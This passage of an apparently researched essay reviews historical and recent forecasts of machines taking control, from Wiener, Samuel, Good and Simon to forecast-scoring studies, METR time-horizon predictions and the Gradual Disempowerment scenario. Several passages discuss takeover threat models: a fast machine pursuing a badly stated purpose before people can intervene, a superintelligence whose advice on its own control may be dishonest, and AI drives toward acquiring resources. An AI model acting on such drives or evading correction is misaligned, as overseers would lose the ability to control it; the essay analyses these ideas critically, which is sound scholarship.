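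One of his examples is poor by this standard. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles because production should have stopped six months earlier. The purpose is wrong, but the machine's speed is not to blame, because the owner had six months to check the warehouse. His other example is much better. He thought that armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles, and that they would have to train them on war games, because enough real nuclear war to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the game's scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules even though the country did not survive, and nobody would have six months to notice the error.

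Wiener also made a weaker argument by comparing machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. He concluded that Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines improved. But the Greek slave had wishes that conflicted with his master's before anyone gave him an order, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would come to have such wishes.

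He gave no date for any of these dangers. The article's only timetable was for chess. Friends of his expected a machine to reach master strength in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to endorse their estimate because he was not a chess expert. The chess computer Belle reached a master's rating in 1983, within that range.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program, as Wiener acknowledged in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a later book on cybernetics and religion. Wiener had built his case on Samuel's work, but Samuel disagreed with him about what it showed. *Science* published Samuel's refutation on 16 September 1960.

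Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, unless it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

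Much of this does not contradict Wiener. His argument about speed and badly stated purposes applies even to a machine with no will, and is strongest for one that follows its instructions exactly. Samuel had written a program that could beat him, so he can't have thought that a programmer foresees every move.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether subsidiary intentions, which follow from a person's instructions, are still under that person's control when the person can neither predict them nor correct them in time. Samuel would say, correctly, that the program's learned refusal of free pieces expressed his own intention, because he had told the program to win and had written the rule for adjusting its weights. Wiener would reply, also correctly, that Samuel had not foreseen the refusal and might not be able to explain it until the game was over.

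Wiener had the stronger argument about control, because control includes the practical ability to overrule a machine. Samuel's argument shows only where the machine's aims came from. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill causes everything it does but still can't stop it. Samuel was right about the comparison with slaves, though. If a machine has only the aims that people gave it and whatever follows from them, it has no reason of its own to resent obedience, so a conflict with its owners would have to come from the aims they gave it.

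In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, agreed with Wiener about originality. He wrote that the cliché that computers do only what people program them to do had "begun to wear thin", now that computers played draughts and proved theorems. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, and Good thought some machine proofs were better than those the programmers would have found. He also suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

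In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said that people "should, in all justice," delegate some perplexing problems to machines. He therefore expected delegation to grow, as Wiener did, so its growth alone could not have settled their argument.

Samuel returned to the dispute more than twenty years later, in comments on one of Wiener's early papers (Samuel, 1981). He accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. But he agreed with Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of machines were those of a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly stated purpose is surely one of those shortcomings. Samuel's remaining complaint was that Wiener's followers were attacking the computer for the failings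 of people.

The same comments help check Wiener's one dated forecast. A newspaper story reposted by Afflictor quotes his rough estimate, also given in his 1950 book, that the machines of the automatic factory would need "10 or 20 years to come into their own", which meant some time between 1960 and 1970, unless a great war or violent political change intervened. In 1981 Samuel wrote that the automatic factory was still not fully realised, explaining that in the early 1950s hardly anyone had understood how much even menial factory work depends on vision. But he added that office computing had developed much faster than Wiener had expected.

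Freethink's article presents Wiener as an alarmist and concludes that his prophecies did not come true. That is fair to his prediction about factories, at least on the date. It is less fair to his 1960 article, which described what would happen if people gave a fast machine the wrong purpose, without predicting when they would do so.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good wanted people to build machines that surpassed them. In the 1962 chapter, he thought the hard part was making a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Isaac Newton only a little more than that. People could educate this last machine, explain its own workings to it, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

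He expected an explosive development in science to follow, and he thought the machines could also give useful political and economic advice. He wrote that they would need to do so to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they would cause. He wanted there to be only one such oracle eventually, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

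His guess for all this, "for what it is worth", was 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would still be very useful for finding information and translating languages. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, stated the argument in the form that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that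 man need ever make".

By definition, a machine that is better than any person at everything intellectual is also better than any person at designing machines. But it does not follow that each new design will be a large improvement on the last, that it will come quickly, or that one machine would outpace the thousands of engineers who already design machines together.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the question more exact by borrowing a number, *k*, from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For machines, it can stand for the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability. If *k* is 0.5, later redesigns add 5, then 2.5, and so on, and the total gain never exceeds 20. If *k* is exactly 1, every redesign adds another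 10. If *k* is 1.1, twenty redesigns add about 573 units in total, and the gains keep growing.

The process can still be slow when *k* is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. A machine that could improve itself by rewriting its software would be like the reaction without the delay. If it had to wait for people to build a new chip factory, they would have time to react.

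Yudkowsky gave arguments for low, middling and high values of *k*. It could be below 1 because many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so reinvested effort soon yields almost nothing. A value slightly above 1 would fit the world economy, which has grown exponentially at a roughly steady rate for many decades as people reinvested their discoveries. The argument for a much higher value is that a machine could reinvest its discoveries in a bigger or faster brain, which people have never been able to do. Nobody had measured *k* in 1965, so Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably".

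Most people who quote Good's sentence about the last invention leave off its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Under this condition, people could stop inventing only if the machine helped them to control it. The condition is awkwardly circular, because they would need the machine to be docile before they had its advice on keeping it docile. They would also have to judge whether they were getting honest advice from something much cleverer than themselves. Good gave no probability that the machine would be docile.

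Good wrote, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was more cautious than his guess of 1978, but compatible with it. He thought the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Nobody had built one by the end of 2000, but he was right about the technique that would lead the field, since today's leading language models are artificial neural networks.

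Good's 1965 paper opened by stating that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, in a short autobiography for an award ceremony, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He still held the same view of what the machines would be able to do, but he no longer believed that anybody would be in a position to wait until they were docile. Barrat found the autobiography among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

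### Simon on ability and employment

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had helped write some of the first AI programs. In a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, written for a book about what companies would be like in 1985, he predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical means to replace every human function in an organisation with a machine. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

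Simon's prediction included managers. He divided their decisions into programmed ones, for which the organisation has a set procedure, such as when to reorder stationery, and nonprogrammed ones, such as whether to enter a new market. Computers were already taking over programmed decisions. He thought research on how people solve problems would soon allow machines to make nonprogrammed decisions too.

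Yet Simon also expected people in 1985 to be working in roughly the same range of occupations as in 1960. His reason was comparative advantage, the economic principle that a task should go to whoever gives up the least other work to do it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose that in an hour a firm's machine can make 60 price forecasts or hold 6 client meetings, while a person can make 2 forecasts or hold 1 meeting. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 forecasts for each meeting it holds, while the person gives up only 2. The firm therefore does best if the person meets the clients and the machine makes the forecasts.

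Simon thought that people would keep this kind of advantage in work that required adapting to rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. He therefore predicted what machines would be able to do, but denied that this would determine which work people delegated to them.

The argument depends on machine time being scarce. If the firm can rent a second machine for less than the person's wage, it will use that machine for the meetings unless the person accepts lower pay. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some work after the tractor arrived, but that work did not always cover the cost of feeding them.

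Comparative advantage also protects people's jobs rather than their authority. A company run on Simon's principle might employ people to drive the bulldozers and calm the customers, while a machine managed the company and decided where to dig and what to charge. Simon's forecast of stable employment and Butler's forecast that machines would rule could therefore both come true.

### Which deadlines have passed

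The table lists these predictions with those of Butler and Turing. Five of its deadlines have passed, and in each case the predicted technology was late. All five concern what machines would be able to do or how soon factories would use them. None of the writers gave a date for people losing control, so the missed deadlines are evidence that they misjudged how fast the technology would develop, but little evidence about whether their mechanisms were right.

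| Author | Mechanism | Condition | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | People depend more and more on machines that they keep improving | People go on building machines | None | Certain; "simply a question of time" |
| Dubarle, 1948 | A state with a governing machine outplays everybody else | Most people are unaware or compliant enough to be predictable | None, but not very soon | A possibility |
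| Wiener, 1950 | Automatic factories take over routine production | No great war or violent political change | 1960 to 1970; passed | A "rough estimate" |
| Turing, 1951 | Thinking machines outstrip people and then take control | Thinking machines are possible | "At some stage" | People should "expect" it |
| Wiener, 1960 | A fast machine carries out a badly stated purpose before anyone can stop it | People cannot interfere in time | None | Disastrous results "are to be expected" |
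| Samuel, 1960 | Machines only carry out their programmers' intentions, so they do not take over | No malfunction | None | Machines "will not and cannot" act without instructions |
| Good, 1962 | A machine learns how it works and designs a better one | Machine intelligence has no ceiling | 1978; passed | A guess; "odds on" that there is no ceiling |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine sets off an intelligence explosion | People need invent nothing more only if the machine is docile enough | End of 2000; passed | "More probable than not" |
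| Simon, 1960 | Machines become able to perform every function in an organisation | Relative costs decide whether anyone uses them | Before 1985; passed | Stated as fact |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines become able to do any human work | Relative costs decide whether anyone uses them | 1985; passed | Stated as fact |
| Good, 1998 | International competition stops people from preventing a takeover | Countries go on competing | None | Thinks people cannot prevent it; "suspects" extinction |

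## How old technology forecasts have been scored

Norbert Wiener, Good and Simon missed all five deadlines that have passed, but five forecasts by three famous men are too few to show whether missing a deadline is unusual. Researchers have scored much larger collections of old forecasts, mostly about inventions, by checking whether each predicted event happened and when. They report success rates from about 35 to almost 80 per cent. The rates differ partly because the researchers chose different kinds of forecast, and partly because they had different rules for scoring vague forecasts and events that came late.

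### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts independently mark each forecast on a five-point scale. Marks of 1 and 2 were for predictions that had come true, with 1 for remarkable ones and 2 for good ones. A 3 meant that the innovation might still happen, and 4 and 5 were for forecasts that were wrong or absurd. A forecast counted as a success if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent succeeded.

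Under this rule, an innovation could fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had happened. If those seven gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, its average was 2.125 and it failed.

The list did best on computing and communication, where Albright reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts were correct, against 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields. The judges gave high marks to satellite broadcasts received at home and to "pervasive business use of computers", and very low ones to human hibernation. Albright attributes the field's success to falling costs, which let more people experiment with computers and so kept the underlying trends going. Good and Simon were also forecasting computers, but they had no such trend to extend, because engineers had no measure of how close a machine was to doing any work that a man can do, as they had for the price of a calculation.

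Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, judges that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They put the odds of each innovation on a second list of 25 "less likely" ones at even, give or take a factor of five, or a probability of up to five in six. They must therefore have thought each of the hundred innovations on their first list was more likely than that, and expected at least 83 of them to happen. This judgment is not certain, because they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so it is hard to tell which of the correct forecasts were impressive and which were obvious.

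Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, scored the same hundred forecasts. He judged that 49 per cent had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25 per cent were close. Counting the close ones would bring his figure to 74 per cent, compared with 45 per cent from Albright's panel. Hines also mentions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his own predictions. People who score their own forecasts know what they meant, but they also have a reason to be generous.

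### Mullins's large collections

Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy The Tauri Group, led a much larger study for the US Department of Defense in 2012. Her team found 2,279 technology forecasts in 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them clear enough to assess, and managed to check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

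*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the forecaster's method and the length of time ahead made a significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. On this evidence, the date Good gave deserved less trust than his prediction that the event would happen, because he was an expert who did not use a numerical method.

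Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 of them from 16 documents on subjects such as population, energy and space travel, and was able to check 435. A forecast succeeded if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded. The rate was 37 per cent for technology and 18 per cent for the economy.

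Turing's 1950 forecast about the imitation game was for 50 years ahead. Mullins's rule would allow an error of 30 per cent of that period, or 15 years on either side of 2000. The experiment in which GPT-4.5 passed was published in 2025, ten years too late. With a margin of 50 per cent, the forecast would have just succeeded. Mullins describes the 30 per cent figure as subjective.

Counting lateness as failure greatly reduced the success rate across the whole sample. Mullins set aside 12 forecasts that had missed by more than 23 years, which left 423. The predicted event had happened at some date for 236 of these, or 56 per cent, but within the permitted years for only 152.

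Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This doesn't show that the five late forecasts by Norbert Wiener, Good and Simon were unusual, because Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened. A forecast like Good's, whose event still hadn't happened when the researchers checked, was left out of the average, however late it was.

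Some of the forecasts were too vague to score without guesswork. A 1964 forecasting exercise at RAND, an American research institute, predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon, but armies had used the bazooka since 1942, so the researchers had to guess what new weapon it meant. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives another example from 1964, that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Judges could easily score this forecast differently, because a chess computer might qualify, or a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else.

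Mullins's claim that every forecasting method beat random guessing is wrong, or at least unproven. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17 per cent. She tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing. The shortfall could have been bad luck, since there were only 58 expert forecasts, but that does not show that the experts did better than chance.

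A study of military forecasts found a much higher success rate over a similar period. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, scored predictions from the 1990s about weapons and other equipment in 2020. Kott wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, that such forecasts are right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and argued that military planners should rely on them. Many measures of weapons' performance have improved steadily for centuries, which probably makes them easier to forecast than the economy. Kott and Perconti also published their scores two years before the forecasts fell due.

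### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine roughly as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and when a prediction gave a date only for a weaker or a superintelligent machine, he used that date unchanged. A survey of many experts counted as one prediction.

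Fifteen of the predictions had expired by 2012, and all fifteen had failed because nobody had yet built such a machine. These failures are weak evidence about the other eighty, because the success rate of expired forecasts is always zero until the predicted event happens. Any accurate forecasts would still be open.

Armstrong and Sotala looked at how far ahead people had placed their dates. The most popular choice was 15 to 25 years, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. When Good published his guess, 1978 was 16 years away, and Simon's 1965 forecast looked 20 years ahead. They suspected, with some reason, that recent forecasters were repeating an old mistake. But if people say "twenty years" in every decade, those in one decade may turn out to be right, and the pattern doesn't show which decade that will be.

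They also tested the joke that AI researchers expect the machines to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the claim because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, Good and Kurzweil were each counted among both experts and non-experts.

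Armstrong compared four groups' predictions of when AI would arrive. People working on general-purpose AI placed 54 per cent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, half of the predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The specialists may have expected AI sooner because they knew more about it, or optimists may have been more likely to become specialists.

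Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases in detail instead of counting successes. The cases included the plans of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, Kurzweil's predictions from 1999, and Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems of almost any design would tend towards certain dangerous behaviours, such as acquiring resources. Omohundro's argument is much closer to a prediction of machines taking control than anything on Kahn and Wiener's list. But Armstrong and his colleagues chose the five cases because they were famous, so the accuracy of these predictions doesn't show how accurate ordinary ones were.

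### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score people who were not famous for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because readers often call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and he asked the research firm Arb to look only at their non-fiction. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and had contractors mark hundreds of predictions.

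Karnofsky reported the results in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), counting only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. Arb also graded each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something that no existing trend suggested. The grades partly make up for the missing comparison that Muehlhauser complained about, but they are opinions. Arb later lowered the grade of one of Clarke's predictions, and Karnofsky disagreed.

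The difficulty of the predictions matters a great deal. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and, elsewhere, that they would have conquered it, so one prediction was bound to be right.

Karnofsky called the three writers' record "mediocre" but not hopeless, and thought modern AI forecasts deserved to be taken more seriously because far more work goes into them. He had a stake in the answer, having already argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. But he chose the writers fairly, before anyone had counted their successes. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists for the same reason. His population differs from Karnofsky's because people get onto such a list by being known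 for their predictions.

### Forecasts of AI since 2022

Recent forecasters have often stated probabilities and agreed in advance how to check the results, which removes much of the guesswork from scoring. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) shows that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

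| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models led to all four of these mistakes, so the mistakes are not independent. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

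The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate forecasters were in the short term and how worried they were about catastrophes later in the century. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose opinion to trust about those long-term risks. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were more accurate, but this does not establish that they are right about where that progress will lead.

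On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, made her forecasts for that year. One was for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of a figure between 15 and 40.

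About a month later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December. However, the test contained few long tasks, and METR's range of uncertainty for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the February measurement was too imprecise to show which of her two forecasts was better.

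She had also given a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was rather high. After the new result, she again thought 10 per cent was about right, although she had raised her estimate of the time horizon more than fourfold.

### Forecasts about who holds authority

Nearly all of these studies scored forecasts of what people would invent, how well it would work or how much of it there would be. Albright's judges thought "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best forecasts on the list. It comes closer to a forecast of delegation, but a business can use computers in every office and still have people make all its decisions.

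Mullins's 35 per cent is an average over forecasts of such things as city populations and spacecraft, and it would change if she had read different documents, so it is not the probability that machines will take control. Her results are more useful for judging the deadlines that Good and Simon missed. Of the 271 failed forecasts in her trimmed sample, 84, or 31 per cent, were about events that did happen, but earlier or later than forecast. A missed date is therefore some evidence against a prediction, but far from a refutation.

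Researchers have scored forecasts about which people would hold authority. Open Philanthropy describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the majority party in a country's legislature would still have its majority two elections later. He could score the answers because governments publish election results, and he knew how often a random guess would be right because each question had a fixed set of answers. There is no comparable official count of how many companies could still overrule their software.

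The organisers of the 2022 tournament had a similar difficulty with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. They solved it in one question by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. Forecasters may disagree about what AGI is, but they can all check what Bostrom has said. Somebody could write a question about machines taking control in the same way, but forecasters would then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as what the machines will do.

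## What a fair test requires

The question about Nick Bostrom had an appointed judge, but Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good appointed nobody to score their predictions and left no rules for doing so. Anyone who tests those predictions now has to write the rules after much of the evidence is in, which makes it easy to pick rules that favour the answer one already believed. A few principles make this harder, and each prevents a particular mistake.

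### Scoring what the forecaster said

A fair test uses the forecaster's own words, conditions and date. Changing any of these means testing a claim that nobody made, such as the prediction that machines will take control by 2951, which combines statements from two of Turing's radio talks.

Living forecasters have the same trouble. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. Interest in the essay rose that summer after OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was strange because, as they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities grow quickly.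 So neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

The exact wording of a prediction can determine whether a result refutes it. The essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. If an experiment found that a chatbot was much better than people at persuading volunteers to give a £20 bonus to charity, that would seem to refute a prediction about persuasion in general. It would not refute this one, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. The self-interest condition also makes the prediction hard to test, since no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

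### Fixing the criterion first

The scorer should decide what would settle a prediction before looking at the data. Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan tried to do this in a conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would think differently if, in 2025 or 2026, there were a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for him to want to use it. He answered that it would be a big shift, and that he would want to understand how half a dozen barriers had been overcome so fast.

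Those two years are nearly over, and companies now sell assistants that send emails and make purchases. But neither Cotra nor Narayanan said how many flights an assistant could get wrong and still count as working, so Cotra could now say in good faith that the condition has been met, and Narayanan that it hasn't. They could have settled the question by requiring an assistant to book the right flight in 99 of 100 attempts, on ordinary websites, with no help.

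A clear criterion can also be nearly useless. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when machines will reach "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defines by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave this a 95 per cent chance by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think the definition is so watered down that we can learn little from the forecast about what AI will do to society, or even about whether it will replace professional workers.

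Narayanan proposes instead to test whole worldviews. Each side would propose a set of indicators, and once the data were gathered, people would judge which worldview fitted better. This suits a claim as broad as machines taking control, which no single yes-or-no question can capture. But hindsight can still bias the verdict, because a judge who knows the result can decide that the inconvenient indicators never mattered much. The remedy is to choose the indicators, the judges and the meaning of each possible result before anyone collects the data.

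### Including the failures

A fair test should include forecasts that failed and forecasts that have been forgotten. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay called "What 2026 looks like". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes his predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate", but says his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as he has conceded. Quoting only the technical predictions would make his record look better than it is. The social predictions are more relevant here, because whether machines take control depends on what people and institutions do with the technology.

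Hit rates depend heavily on which forecasts a researcher collects, so a fair test also includes predictions that nothing much would happen. Samuel's claim that machines would never act without instructions was as much a forecast as Wiener's warning, and both should be scored.

Records of events can be just as selective. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, takes its cases from news reports, so journalists' choices shape what gets in. This could seriously distort a test of whether machines have taken control. A newspaper will report that a bank has handed its loan decisions to an AI system, but its reporters may never hear that the bank took them back a year later. Someone who relied on the newspapers would conclude that organizations never take decisions back from automated systems.

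### What a quiet year is worth

How much the years without a machine takeover count against the prediction depends on when the takeover was supposed to happen. People often argue that the prediction was wrong simply because machines have not taken control yet.

Suppose that in 1951 somebody gave a takeover by machines a probability of one half and thought that, if it came, it was equally likely in any of the next thousand years. (The thousand years come from Turing's remark about machine intelligence, not from any forecast of a takeover.) Seventy-five years have now passed without one. If a takeover is coming, the chance that it would not have arrived yet is 925 in 1,000, or 0.925. If it is never coming, the chance is 1. The updated probability that it will come is

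(0.5 × 0.925) ÷ (0.5 × 0.925 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4625 ÷ 0.9625 ≈ 0.48

Seventy-five years without machines taking control have lowered the probability that the prediction is true by about two percentage points. That is far from refuting the prediction, but it doesn't support it either, because the prediction could hardly have failed by now. The probability would fall to a third after 500 years without machines taking control, and to about 9% after 900 years.

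Suppose the same person had started with a probability of one half in 1966 and thought the event, if it came at all, was equally likely in each year up to the end of 2000. If it had not happened by halfway through that period, the probability would have fallen to a third. If it had still not happened by 1 January 2001, the probability would have been zero.

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century had a deadline of this kind, and it failed. But he had only called the machine "more probable than not". If he meant 60 per cent, he gave failure a 40 per cent chance, while a rival who gave the machine a 10 per cent chance would have put failure at 90 per cent. The failure therefore favours the rival's judgement by a little more than two to one, which is some evidence, but not enough to settle which of them to trust next time.

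The result depends heavily on the assumption that every year is equally likely. If machines can take control only once they can think, a takeover was impossible in 1960 whichever side was right, so its absence that year favors neither side. Turing's prediction included this condition, so even the fall from 0.50 to 0.48 is probably too large.

### The rival explanations

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would have been less probable under some alternative, so a test has to include that alternative. In his two letters, Butler drew opposite conclusions from the same facts and didn't tell readers how to choose between them. The two sides today have written far more about the reasons for their expectations.

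Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any machine trying to take it. In their view, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions have always needed human work and judgement. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their labour.

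Governments have needed people in the same way, to pay taxes, fight and staff the offices, and any of these people can refuse. Even a dictator must keep the secret police reasonably content. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and so can more easily ignore them.

Kulveit and colleagues then suppose that AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply. In their scenario, firms, workers and governments each make decisions that are sensible for themselves. Firms that keep people closely involved in every decision lose business to firms that don't. Employers and workers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to refuse. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to educate workers or listen to them, and automated security forces don't refuse orders.

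This is a version of control by dependence, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will no longer need people, whereas Butler feared that people would be unable to do without machines.

Obvious remedies may only move the problem. If most people lose their wages, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. The change might also be hard to see. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while they decide less and less of what the economy does, so statistics on income and growth could look excellent throughout. People struggle to afford necessities only in absolute disempowerment.

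The argument has a serious weakness as a forecast because nobody has seen what happens when institutions don't need people. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of this need is hard to recognise because it has never been absent. Oil states are the nearest comparison, and they don't all behave alike. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may outlast the dependence on people that helped to create them.

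*Gradual Disempowerment* also gives no date or probability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped for thirty years, the prediction would be untested rather than wrong.

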